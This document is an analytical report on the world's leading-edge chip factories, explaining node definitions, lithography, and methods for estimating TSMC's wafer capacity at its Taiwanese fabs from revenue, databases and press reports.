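# The world's leading-edge chip factories: where they are, how much they make, and what their concentration means

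## What counts as leading-edge chip production

Leading-edge chip production means making processors with the finest manufacturing processes in commercial use, which the industry labels 5 nm, 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The chips go into phones, servers and the accelerators that train and run AI models. Three companies make nearly all of them: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Most of the capacity is in Taiwan. Export controls, subsidies and proposals to monitor AI hardware all depend on a list of these factories, and which factories are listed depends on how "leading-edge" is defined.

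### From design to packaged chip

A chip begins as a set of design files that lay out billions of transistors and the wires between them. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints that layout on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced printing machines, describes the cycle in its *Strategic report*. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist, and projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto it through a mask. Baking and developing fix the pattern. Gases then etch away the excess material, a beam of ions may tune the silicon's electrical properties, and the fab strips off the leftover resist. The fab repeats this cycle for every layer. Turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

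By then, the wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. A saw separates them into dies, and a packaging plant mounts the working dies and connects them to the rest of the device. An ordinary package may hold one die, but AI chips hold several. In Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, two large logic dies sit beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a densely wired slice of silicon, according to the research group Epoch AI.

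Most fab lists cover only front-end manufacturing, the printing of wafers. *The chip landscape*, the first analysis from a database of 1,433 fabs that the OECD is building, leaves out packaging. That omission has become more serious. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. A country with many leading-edge fabs but no advanced packaging still has to ship its wafers abroad before the chips can be used in data centres.

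Companies build large sites in phases, each with its own cleanroom and close to a full factory in size, so one source may count one fab where another counts four. Company figures may also include packaging plants. Wei confirmed that this was true of the "four or more" extra fabs he told analysts TSMC would build in Arizona. Capacity in wafers per month is a steadier measure than the number of buildings, though estimating it has its own problems.

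### Logic and memory

The OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers*, a classification for chip statistics, sorts chips into logic, memory, analog and others. Logic chips compute, and memory chips store data temporarily (DRAM, from which manufacturers build HBM) or permanently (NAND flash). Analog chips handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage.

The distinction matters because memory makers also use fine processes. The OECD finds that most wafer capacity between 6 nm and 22 nm is in fabs that make DRAM and NAND. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity falls in that range, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make so much memory there. Classifying fabs by nanometres alone would therefore count much of South Korea's memory capacity as advanced processor capacity.

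Leading-edge logic and memory production are easy to separate once the chip type is known, because most of these fabs specialise in one or the other. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make logic below 20 nm, 96% make only logic. More than 88% of the 79 fabs for DRAM and NAND make only memory. Older logic fabs much more often make a mix of chip types, and many can switch to analog or power chips when market conditions change.

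### What a node name means

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named with a length such as "3 nm". Through the 1970s and 1980s, that number matched both the length of the transistor's gate and half the spacing between wires, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than everything else, and transistors of the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. The industry kept naming nodes in the old pattern, and today no part of a "3 nm" transistor has to measure 3 nm.

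Engineers who want a physical measure use the spacing between neighbouring gates and the spacing between neighbouring wires. Multiplying the two spacings gives roughly the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Transistor density, in millions per square millimetre, gives a similar comparison in one number.

Node names also don't match between companies. One engineer told Semiconductor Engineering's *Nodes vs node lets* that a node name is now "more like a marketing-based number". *Nanometer Nonsense*, an editorial by the analysis firm TechInsights, criticizes the 4 nm label. Samsung's 4LPX process has the same dimensions as its earlier 5LPE, and even a "real" 4 nm process shrinks the area by only about 10%. It therefore makes sense to include 4 nm in a 5 nm class.

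Node names are still useful as labels for process generations. Companies publish them, and within one company a lower number normally means a newer and better process. But they are not measurements, and two companies' 7 nm processes are not necessarily interchangeable.

### Three changes in technology

Some generations brought a change in the transistor or in the machines that print it, and the common thresholds follow these breaks.

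A transistor's gate is the electrode that switches current through a channel of silicon. In the older planar design, the gate lies on top of a flat channel. As the channel gets shorter, the gate controls it less well, and current leaks through when the transistor should be off. In a FinFET transistor, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, which reduces the leakage. According to the OECD, the move from planar to FinFET transistors came with processes smaller than 22 nm and made both design and production more complex and costly.

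Around 5 nm the break comes in lithography, the printing step. The smallest feature that a machine can print follows the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The feature size a lithography machine can print is CD = k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33. λ/NA is therefore about 143 nm for DUV and 41 nm for EUV, so at equal k₁ an EUV machine prints features roughly three and a half times finer.

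A fab without EUV can still make fine patterns through multiple patterning, which splits one layer among several masks and prints them in successive exposures. Every extra exposure adds masks, process steps and chances of misalignment, which raise cost and tend to lower yield, the share of working chips. EUV prints such a layer in one exposure, but fabs reserve it for the most intricate layers and still print most of a chip's layers with DUV machines.

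Commercial fabs normally use EUV for 5 nm and below. The OECD states that a fab needs it, but physics does not strictly require it. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses DUV for both its current and next processes, which Epoch AI describes as 5–7 nm-class. Using DUV at this level gives lower throughput and a riskier process than EUV would.

ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines. A Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source in 2026, but a light source is only one component of a lithography machine. The experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Chinese industry is further along with DUV. The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, reports that mass production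 of water-immersion DUV machines has begun, but it cites only one source.

The newest change is again to the transistor. In gate-all-around designs, the channel is made of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate completely surrounds each one. TSMC adopted this structure, also known as nanosheet, at 2 nm, and its next full node, A14, will use a second generation of it.

### Where to draw the line

Four thresholds turn up most often in statistics, company accounts and law.

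| Threshold | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 nm | OECD node range | Processes that normally need EUV |
| 7 nm and below | TSMC accounts, as "advanced technology" | Adds the 7 nm generation, which DUV can print |
| 16/14 nm or less, or any non-planar transistor | US export rules, as "advanced-node" logic | All FinFET and gate-all-around logic |
| Under 20 nm | OECD category "advanced logic" | In practice, nearly the same fabs as the US rule |

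The US definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the export regulations. Because node names are loose, *Part 772* ties "16/14 nm" to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, so a company cannot escape the rule by renaming its process. It also makes the transistor's structure a separate test, so a FinFET chip falls under the rule even if its maker calls it 22 nm. In US law, "advanced-node" also covers memory, such as NAND with 128 or more layers.

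The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the node despite its defects because a manufacturer always knows which process it is running, as the agency explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A customer can misstate how powerful a chip will be, and the manufacturer may have trouble checking this from the design file.

US subsidy rules under the CHIPS Act, reproduced in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), also classify logic of the 28 nm generation or older as legacy. Planar logic at 22 nm is therefore too new to be legacy under these rules but doesn't count as advanced under the other set.

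Depending on the definition, China can be described as the third-largest producer of advanced logic or as having no leading-edge production. The best process that China's SMIC has in mass production is N+3, which Epoch AI considers 7 nm-class. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P. SMIC counts as an advanced producer under the US rule, the OECD's 20 nm line and TSMC's definition. China therefore comes third in the OECD's ranking of capacity below 20 nm, after Taiwan and the United States and ahead of South Korea. If the line is set below 6 nm, N+3 no longer qualifies, but South Korea still counts as a producer because Samsung makes 5 nm-class and finer chips.

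The effect on TSMC is smaller. Processes at 7 nm and below brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Without 7 nm the share would be 66%.

In this report, "leading-edge logic" means 5 nm-class processes and finer, and "advanced logic" means 7 nm-class and finer. Leading-edge logic includes the chips that compete at the top of the AI market. The broader category is needed because the 5 nm cutoff would exclude China's best AI processors.

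### Who designs and who manufactures

Few companies that sell chips under their own names own a fab that could make them. Nvidia, AMD and Apple are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. A foundry, such as TSMC or SMIC, manufactures other companies' designs. An integrated device manufacturer makes its own designs in its own fabs, as memory companies do. Samsung and Intel make their own chips and also take outside orders. Huawei designs the Ascend, China's best-known AI chip, and SMIC is now its main manufacturer.

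Who can use a fab depends on its owner's business model. The OECD notes that a foundry's capacity is open to any designer, while an integrated manufacturer's capacity serves only that company. Two fabs with equal output can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a customer that has lost access to TSMC.

A country's capacity also depends on whether fabs are counted by location or by ownership. A TSMC fab in Arizona counts as American by location and Taiwanese by ownership.

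Far fewer companies can manufacture leading-edge chips than can design or package them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed 33 approved chip designers and 24 approved packaging and testing companies. It placed the reporting duties on the manufacturers, reasoning that only a small number of them can make such chips.

### Why so few firms remain

Cost is the obvious reason. In July 2026, TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona to pay for the "four or more" plants that Wei mentioned. That is an average of no more than $25 billion per plant, but a leading-edge wafer fab probably costs more than the average because the total includes packaging plants. TSMC set its 2026 capital budget at $60–64 billion, with 70–80% of it, or about $42–51 billion, for advanced processes.

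TSMC can pay for this out of sales. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of about $24 billion on revenue of $40.2 billion, and its capital spending was $15.7 billion. A rival with fewer customers faces much the same cost of developing a process but has fewer wafers to spread it over. Scale also matters inside the fab. In the OECD's data, the average advanced logic fab can start 72,000 wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents (32,000 of the 12-inch wafers it actually uses), compared with 47,000 for older logic, and the average is rising as equipment gets more expensive. GlobalFoundries, one of the larger foundries, stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 and has kept to older generations since.

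Entering leading-edge production takes years as well as money. Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". TSMC plans volume production of A14 for 2028, so by that estimate the work would have begun between 2021 and 2023. Customers are involved for much of that period because, by Wei's account, they need about five years to learn the process, run test chips and plan capacity with the foundry. A company that decided in 2026 to compete at the leading edge would be aiming at the processes of the early 2030s.

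Wei was answering a question about competitors, and as head of the market leader he has an incentive to make the barrier to entry sound high. Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report* records that one newcomer, Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, still managed to prototype a 2 nm gate-all-around process in 2025. It had working transistors of the newest type within three years of its founding. Rapidus must still raise its yield, win customers and reach volume production, and companies with far more experience have failed at these steps.

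## How to estimate a fab's capacity

TSMC publishes one capacity figure for the whole company and does not split it by fab or node, so analysts mapping leading-edge production have to estimate the breakdown. They usually start with the company's disclosures, take estimates for individual fabs from commercial databases, and update them with supply-chain reports. They then check whether the estimated number of wafers fits the company's revenue and whether the company has installed enough equipment to make them.

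A fab's capacity is the maximum number of wafers it can process in a month, which is how the OECD defines wafer starts per month (WSPM). Capacity does not depend on what chips the fab makes or how many of them work. Actual starts are lower when machines stand idle, but they are close to capacity at a node with more orders than fabs can fill, as 3 nm was in 2026.

### Company disclosures

TSMC puts its annual capacity in 2025 at more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers, or about 1.4 million a month. That covers every fab it manages, from an old 6-inch plant in Taiwan to the new one in Arizona. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 15.0 million wafers for the same year, which is at most 88% of capacity. These totals are upper limits on any estimate for a single node, but very loose ones, because most of the wafers come from older processes.

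TSMC also publishes its revenue from each node every quarter, but revenue shares are a poor guide to capacity shares because wafer prices differ so much between nodes. In the second quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 30% of wafer revenue, yet the highest press estimate of its capacity at the time, 175,000 wafers a month, was only about 12% of TSMC's total capacity in 2025. The average TSMC wafer is much cheaper than a 3 nm wafer. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC shipped 4.17 million wafers and earned roughly $30.6 billion in wafer revenue, or about $7,300 per wafer (TSMC, 2026).

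When the company does discuss the capacity of a new node, it tends to give growth rates instead of levels, so an outsider needs a starting figure from another source.

### Commercial databases

Lists of individual fabs come mainly from two suppliers. SEMI, the chip industry's global association, publishes World Fab Watch, which is updated every quarter and gives the location, volume, technical capabilities and planned expansions of more than 1,500 fabs. TechInsights' 300mm Watch covers only fabs that use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, but these include all of today's advanced logic and memory fabs. The OECD combined both with a third dataset and its own desk research to build its database of 1,433 fabs.

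Of those fabs, 1,326 are in production, 53 are under construction and 54 are planned. A fab counts as in production as soon as it makes its first test wafers, and the database as a whole includes 145 research and pilot lines.

The capacity figures are the suppliers' informed estimates. The OECD considers confidence intervals for them meaningless because nobody has measured the true values, so a reader can't tell from the database whether a given fab's figure is off by 5% or 50%.

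Data on process nodes are even weaker. SEMI lists one feature size per fab, often the finest the fab can make, while TechInsights gives a range with rough shares. The same fab may appear as 40 nm in one and as a mix of 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm in the other. Assigning all of a fab's wafers to its finest process overstates capacity at that process, and the OECD warns that the commercial data are biased in this direction. The lists also differ from what companies advertise. Samsung offers 4, 5 and 7 nm logic, but SEMI's entries for its foundry business include nothing between 3 nm and 8 nm. SEMI also lists a 9 nm process for GlobalFoundries, whose finest advertised process is 12 nm, so a search of SEMI's database for logic below 10 nm would wrongly include the company.

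The OECD thinks its estimate of China's capacity is probably too low. Chinese manufacturers have little incentive to disclose what they can make, and in some cases the commercial databases added information on Chinese fabs only after the press had reported new investments.

Outdated data is a further problem at the leading edge. The OECD's three sources date from the third quarter of 2025, September 2024 and summer 2023. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a Chinese news report by 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, so none of them can include that output. The databases are most useful for facts that change more slowly, such as where a fab is, who owns it, what wafer size it uses and whether it makes logic or memory. The OECD's agreements with its suppliers allow it to publish only totals by economy, so readers can't use its figures to check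 an estimate for one plant.

### Supply-chain reports

Newer figures come from Taiwanese newspapers and trade publications, which cite unnamed people at TSMC's suppliers. These people have reason to know TSMC's plans, since the company had recently shared its 2027 expansion plans for 2 nm and 3 nm with its suppliers, according to a Korean report by 정 (2026), *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*. Such newspaper and trade reports are usually the only public source for one company's capacity at a single node.

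Several articles that give the same capacity figure may share one source. On August 3, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) repeated an Economic Daily News forecast that 2 nm production would approach 100,000 wafers a month by year-end. Two days later, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) carried the same newspaper's forecast, by way of a Chinese website. Both articles therefore rely on a single anonymous source.

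Reports with separate origins often disagree. For 3 nm, TrendForce gives nearly 150,000 wafer starts a month in the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter. Timing may explain some of the gap, since capacity was growing quickly and few reports specify a month. For later in 2026, 정 and TrendForce both give 180,000, while the newsletter Global Semi Research expects 200,000.

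### Checking 3 nm output against revenue

A foundry sells wafers, so dividing its revenue from a node by the price of a wafer gives the number it sold:

wafers per month = (quarterly revenue × share from wafers × node's share of wafer revenue) ÷ (3 × price per wafer)

TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attribute 84.5% of the second quarter's $40.2 billion in revenue to wafers, and 30% of the wafer revenue to 3 nm. That is about $10.1 billion from 3 nm, or $3.4 billion a month. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites an EE Times figure of around $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. At that price, TSMC sold about 169,000 wafers a month, close to the reported capacity of 175,000.

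The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of price alone can change the result by half. The same TrendForce article also cites supply-chain sources who put the price at $25,000–27,000, which would reduce the result to 125,000–135,000 wafers. Beebom's *TSMC hiking 3nm chip prices due to AI demand* gives a range that starts at $18,000, which would raise it to 188,000.

The wafers that TSMC sold between April and June had entered its fabs months earlier, when capacity was lower. 정 reports that capacity was only 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so sales of 169,000 a month would have been more than the fabs could have started.

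Repeating the calculation for the quarters on either side helps to narrow down the price.

| Quarter of 2026 | 3 nm revenue | Wafers a month at $20,000 | Wafers a month at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $7.8 billion | 130,000 | 104,000 |
| Second | $10.1 billion | 169,000 | 135,000 |
| Third | $13.0 billion | 217,000 | 174,000 |

The third-quarter row uses 郑's figures for revenue ($46.72 billion) and the 3 nm share (33%), and assumes that wafers again made up 84.5% of sales. At $20,000 a wafer, TSMC would have sold 217,000 wafers a month, more than even Global Semi Research's estimate of its capacity. At $25,000, each quarter's sales roughly fit the capacity the press reported for the previous quarter, although the third-quarter figure fits only the top of TechNode's range.

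The average price by mid-2026 was therefore probably nearer $25,000 than $20,000. It may also have risen during the year, since TechNode reported that TSMC planned to charge up to 15% more for 3 nm in the second half. On this reading, TSMC's 3 nm capacity was about 150,000–175,000 wafers a month in mid-2026 and heading for about 180,000 by the end of the year. Second-quarter sales were lower, at around 135,000 wafers a month, because those wafers had been started earlier, when capacity was lower.

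The check works only if the price and the capacity figure come from independent sources. For example, TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) combines a cost and price model with TechInsights' 300mm Watch database and TSMC's filings. Using a price from that report to confirm a capacity figure from 300mm Watch would be partly circular.

### The 2 nm ramp

A new node has no sales history, so the estimate must start from the company's targets. TrendForce reports that TSMC aims for first-year 2 nm output 45% higher than its 3 nm output in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* cites press reports that 3 nm capacity was around 60,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2023. Multiplying by 1.45 gives 87,000 for 2 nm at the end of 2026, which Tom's Hardware rounds to 90,000.

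This calculation applies a target for a full year's output to a year-end monthly rate, so it is right only if both nodes ramped up along similar curves. The 60,000 figure is also unconfirmed. Still, the result falls within the range reported in the press. TrendForce reports more than 80,000 by early in the fourth quarter and nearly 100,000 by year-end, and 정 gives 90,000 for year-end. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is 90,000, give or take 10,000.

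TSMC's 2 nm revenue seems at first too low for the number of wafers TrendForce says it has started. TrendForce reports that 2 nm wafer starts reached 50,000–60,000 a month in the first half of the year. At about $30,000 a wafer, TrendForce's price for 2 nm, that many wafers would bring in $4.5–5.4 billion a quarter. TSMC's 2 nm revenue in the second quarter was NT$31.9 billion (about $1 billion), or 3% of its wafer revenue. At the same price, that is equivalent to about 11,000 wafers a month.

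Most of the difference comes from delay, since a wafer spends months in the fab before TSMC can sell it. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, but its accounts show no 2 nm revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Until a wafer is sold, TSMC counts it as inventory. Its work in process (unfinished wafers and other goods) rose from NT$188.0 billion to NT$283.9 billion in the first six months of 2026. The increase was three times the quarter's 2 nm revenue, even though inventory is valued at cost and revenue includes profit.

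Some of those unfinished wafers were 3 nm, which was also growing. But on TSMC's second-quarter call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang attributed a rise in inventory from 80 to 87 days of sales mainly to the 2 nm ramp. The reported 50,000–60,000 is also more likely to be the rate TSMC had reached by mid-year than a six-month average, so there were probably fewer wafers in progress than if TSMC had run at that rate throughout.

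Sales have since begun to catch up. In the third quarter, 2 nm made up 8% of wafer revenue, or about 35,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes that quarter's fall in gross margin to larger 2 nm shipments. If starts reached 50,000–60,000 a month by mid-2026, sales should reach about the same rate around the fourth quarter. Given TSMC's revenue forecast of $52.3–54.3 billion for that quarter, 2 nm would then make up 10–12% of wafer revenue. A much lower share would suggest that the press figure for starts was too high or that many wafers failed before shipment.

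### Checking against equipment

A fab can't start more wafers than its machines can handle, so spending on equipment gives a second check. TSMC's accounts separate machinery in use from equipment it is still installing. In the first half of 2026, it added NT$1,135 billion (about $36 billion) to machinery in use, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Over the same months, the value of equipment under installation and unfinished construction fell by about a third. Quarterly depreciation, which starts once an asset is ready for use, rose 20% between the first and second quarters.

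All of this supports the reports of a rapid expansion. But the accounts don't break down machinery by node or site, and they include packaging equipment, so they can't show how the new capacity was split between 2 nm and 3 nm.

Multiplying the number of phases at a site by the capacity of each gives a rough maximum. Global Semi Research expects a 3 nm phase to reach 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting production. TSMC is ramping up five 2 nm fabs in 2026, and if each is about the size of a 3 nm phase, together they will make about 125,000 wafers a month once full. A year-end figure of 80,000–100,000 is plausible because the fabs started at different times, but 150,000 would exceed this rough maximum.

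The number of lithography machines in a fab, where known, allows a finer check on its capacity. Each month, the fab can start at most as many wafers as the number of exposures its machines can complete divided by the number each wafer needs. EUV machines are the natural ones to count at a leading-edge fab, but outsiders seldom know how many a fab has, and a machine that has arrived may still be months from production.

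### Common errors

Mixing wafer sizes produces the largest errors. A 12-inch wafer has (12 ÷ 8)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, so 175,000 12-inch wafers equal about 394,000 8-inch equivalents. The OECD reports capacity in 8-inch equivalents and TSMC in 12-inch equivalents. Dividing TSMC's unconverted figure by the OECD's world total would make the company's share look less than half its true size. When one estimate of a fab's capacity is a little over twice another, the units are the first thing to check.

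Capacity tables often list planned capacity in the same column as installed capacity. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, but it doesn't plan to start volume production there until the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. The OECD's "planned" category can include fabs whose construction is five or more years away. Some planned fabs are never built, and the OECD lists Intel's fab in Magdeburg, Germany, among those that data providers once expected to open but later marked as delayed or on hold.

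Converted lines are easy to count twice. TSMC is turning some of its 5 nm capacity in Taiwan into 3 nm capacity, and Tom's Hardware reports that 3 nm reuses 85–90% of the tools. Counting the new 3 nm capacity therefore means subtracting the 5 nm capacity it replaces. TSMC also shifts capacity between 7, 5 and 3 nm as orders change, so the sum of the maximums for each node can exceed what its fabs can run at one time.

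Annual output can also grow at a different rate from monthly capacity. Wei, TSMC's chairman, expects 2 nm output to double in 2027, while 정 expects monthly capacity to rise only from 90,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 110,000 by mid-2027. Both can be right because 2026 was a ramp-up year that began with very few wafers, which lowered its annual total.

Finally, wafer starts alone don't determine how many working chips a fab makes. Fabs scrap some wafers before they are finished, and the number of usable chips on the rest depends on die size and yield, which capacity figures don't include.

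## Taiwan's leading-edge fabs

TSMC makes all of Taiwan's leading-edge logic chips, nearly all of them at Fab 18 in Tainan, Fab 20 in Hsinchu and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung. Fab 15 in Taichung makes 7 nm-class chips, which count as advanced but not leading-edge. TSMC is also building Fab 25 in Taichung for the generation after 2 nm.

In the table, C marks information from TSMC. E marks outside estimates, which include press reports and calculations from TSMC's revenue.

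| Site | City | Processes | Phases | Wafers a month | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 15 | Taichung | 7 nm (C); 6 nm and some 3 nm (E) | Not published | 135,000–150,000 (E) | Running at full load (E) |
| Fab 18 | Tainan | 5 nm and 3 nm (C) | 8 (E) | 3 nm: about 180,000 (E); 5 nm: over 100,000 (E) | Running (C) |
| Fab 20 | Hsinchu | 2 nm (C); A16 (E) | 2 ramping up, 2 under construction (E) | 80,000–100,000 together with Fab 22 (E) | Ramping up (C) |
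| Fab 22 | Kaohsiung | 2 nm (C); A16 (E) | 3 ramping up, 2 under construction (E) | See Fab 20 | Ramping up (C) |
| Fab 25 | Taichung | A14 (C); A13 and A12 (E) | 4 planned (E) | None yet | Under construction (C) |
| New 3 nm fabs | Tainan | 3 nm (C) | 2 (C) | None yet | Production due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028 (C) |

### Fab 15 and Fab 18

The estimate for Fab 15 covers its newer half, Fab 15B. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) puts its output at 4,500–5,000 wafers a day, or 135,000–150,000 a month, based on an interview with an industry expert. TSMC's revenue makes this plausible. The 7 nm generation brought in 11% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $3.7 billion. At that output, this is $8,300–9,200 per wafer, somewhat above the average for TSMC wafers and far below the figure for 3 nm.

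Sources disagree on how many of Fab 18's phases make 3 nm chips. Tom's Hardware counts four phases for 5 nm and four for 3 nm. Global Semi Research says that the half called Fab 18B has eight phases, P1 to P8, all for 3 nm. At 25,000 wafers a month each, those eight would make 200,000. TSMC's *Contact Information* gives Fab 18A and Fab 18B the same address, and P1 to P8 are more likely the phases of the whole site. If so, Global Semi Research has counted the 5 nm phases as 3 nm ones.

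If Fab 18 has eight phases, as Tom's Hardware counts, 25,000 wafers a month per phase is too low. In the second quarter, 5 nm and 3 nm wafers brought TSMC about $21.4 billion, or 63% of its wafer revenue. Even if every one of those wafers had sold for $25,000, the likely price at 3 nm, TSMC would have sold 285,000 a month. The true number must be higher because 5 nm wafers sell for less. Eight phases making 25,000 each would produce only 200,000 a month, and TSMC's first Arizona fab is too small to make up the difference. The phases at Fab 18 therefore probably average more than 30,000 wafers a month.

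The table's 5 nm figure also comes from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned about $11.2 billion from 5 nm in the quarter, which equals at least 150,000 wafers a month at the 3 nm price. Some of those wafers came from Arizona, so Fab 18 probably made more than 100,000 a month.

### Fab 20 and Fab 22

TSMC is ramping up 2 nm production in two cities at once. In TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), senior vice president Hou Yongqing said that five 2 nm fabs would begin ramping up in 2026. Tom's Hardware identifies them as phases 1 and 2 of Fab 20 and phases 1 to 3 of Fab 22.

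TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds up Expansion in Taiwan* (2026), which gathers Taiwanese press reports, described the progress of Fab 22's phases in February. Phase 1 had been in volume production since the second half of 2025, phase 2 was in trial production, and phase 3 was a nearly finished building shell. By June, Tom's Hardware listed phase 3 as equipped and due to ramp up by the end of the year.

Only three phases were ramping up in the middle of the year, so the 50,000–60,000 wafer starts a month that TrendForce reported for that period would be 17,000–20,000 per phase. *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) similarly reported in July that one plant had reached 20,000. TrendForce's roundup also gives an expected 20,000–25,000 wafers a month at Fab 20, which would fit one phase better than two. No source gives a reliable split between the two sites at the end of 2026, so the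 table gives a joint figure.

The same fabs can make A16, which TSMC scheduled for volume production in the second half of 2026. A16 uses the 2 nm transistor but moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, leaving more room on the front for signal wiring.

### Fab 25

TSMC names its next generations in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 is its "1.4 nm" process. As with earlier nodes, the name exaggerates the physical change. If every dimension shrank by 30%, as the step from 2 to 1.4 implies, a chip of the same size would hold about twice as many transistors, but TSMC expects A14 to raise chip density by close to 20%. It also expects A14 to use 25–30% less power at the same speed.

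Press reports collected by TrendForce describe four planned fabs at Fab 25, a site for TSMC's A14 process. Foundation work began in late 2025. Risk production, the first run of customers' wafers before a process is fully proven, should follow by late 2027, and volume production in the second half of 2028. TSMC has confirmed both years. Phase 3 of Fab 20 is also likely to make A14 chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

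Fab 25 will probably open with the kind of EUV machine that TSMC uses now. The next kind, high-NA EUV, prints finer features. According to 张, Wei plans to adopt it only in 2030, when its cost should be low enough for volume production.

### How the sites work as one system

TSMC runs six Taiwanese sites through a central control system called the Super Manufacturing Platform. The system covers Fabs 15, 18, 20 and 22, as well as Fabs 12 and 14, which mainly make older generations of chips. The six sites had capacity for more than 13 million wafers in 2025, about three-quarters of the company's total.

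TSMC calls these sites "gigafabs", its term for fabs with a capacity of more than 100,000 wafers a month. The label is not evidence of current capacity, since Fabs 20 and 22 both have it even though their combined capacity at the end of 2026 was probably no more than 100,000 wafers a month.

Each manufacturing step has a recipe that sets conditions such as temperature, gas flow and time. Tom's Hardware describes a system in which phases share recipes, machine settings, measurements and methods of improving yield. Parts of this description are informed guesses, because TSMC has published few details. TSMC does say the system makes it cheaper to requalify a chip, which means testing it again after production moves to another fab. Customers have less to retest when two phases match more closely, so TSMC can move orders between them more freely.

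Shared methods also help engineers improve a new process faster. When they find the cause of a defect in one phase, they can apply the fix in the others, and five phases produce more data on defects than one. Running several phases also protects customers' supply if contamination or a machine failure stops one of them.

Global Semi Research reports that Fab 15B in Taichung has taken over orders from other fabs because 5 nm and 3 nm share some equipment for back-end processes. In a wafer fab, "back end" normally means the wiring on top of the finished transistors. If it means that here, a wafer could start in Tainan and receive its wiring in Taichung. Adding the output of the two fabs would then count that wafer twice, and Fab 15B's daily output would overstate how many 7 nm-class wafers it starts.

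### Converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm

TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes both use FinFET transistors and EUV lithography, which helps explain why the company can keep 85–90% of the tools when it converts a line between them. Conversion is easier at Fab 18 because it runs both processes, so the machines and engineers are already on site.

TSMC's revenue is consistent with large-scale conversion. Revenue from 5 nm stayed at about $11 billion in both the second and third quarters of 2026, while revenue from 3 nm rose from about $10 billion to $13 billion. Weak demand for 5 nm could produce the same pattern, but TSMC was short of leading-edge capacity at the time. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was still adjusting how it divided that capacity among customers.

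Global Semi Research reports that TSMC is installing 3 nm equipment in part of Fab 15B, aiming to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. Using an existing fab saves the time needed to build a cleanroom and hire a workforce, but TSMC has to supply the 3 nm tools. Any 3 nm wafers made there are part of the 180,000 that the table lists under Fab 18, because the press estimates cover the whole company.

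TSMC could also convert lines to newer processes. Global Semi Research considers 3 nm and 2 nm equipment compatible enough that some of the phases planned for 3 nm in Tainan could switch to 2 nm if demand for 2 nm grows faster.

### What this means for capacity figures

A capacity figure for one node at one site shows how TSMC has allocated its machines at a particular time. Converting a 5 nm line to 3 nm removes 5 nm capacity, so a rise in 3 nm capacity does not necessarily mean that TSMC can make more leading-edge wafers. If a 3 nm wafer needs more time on the EUV machines than a 5 nm wafer, conversion reduces the total number TSMC can make.

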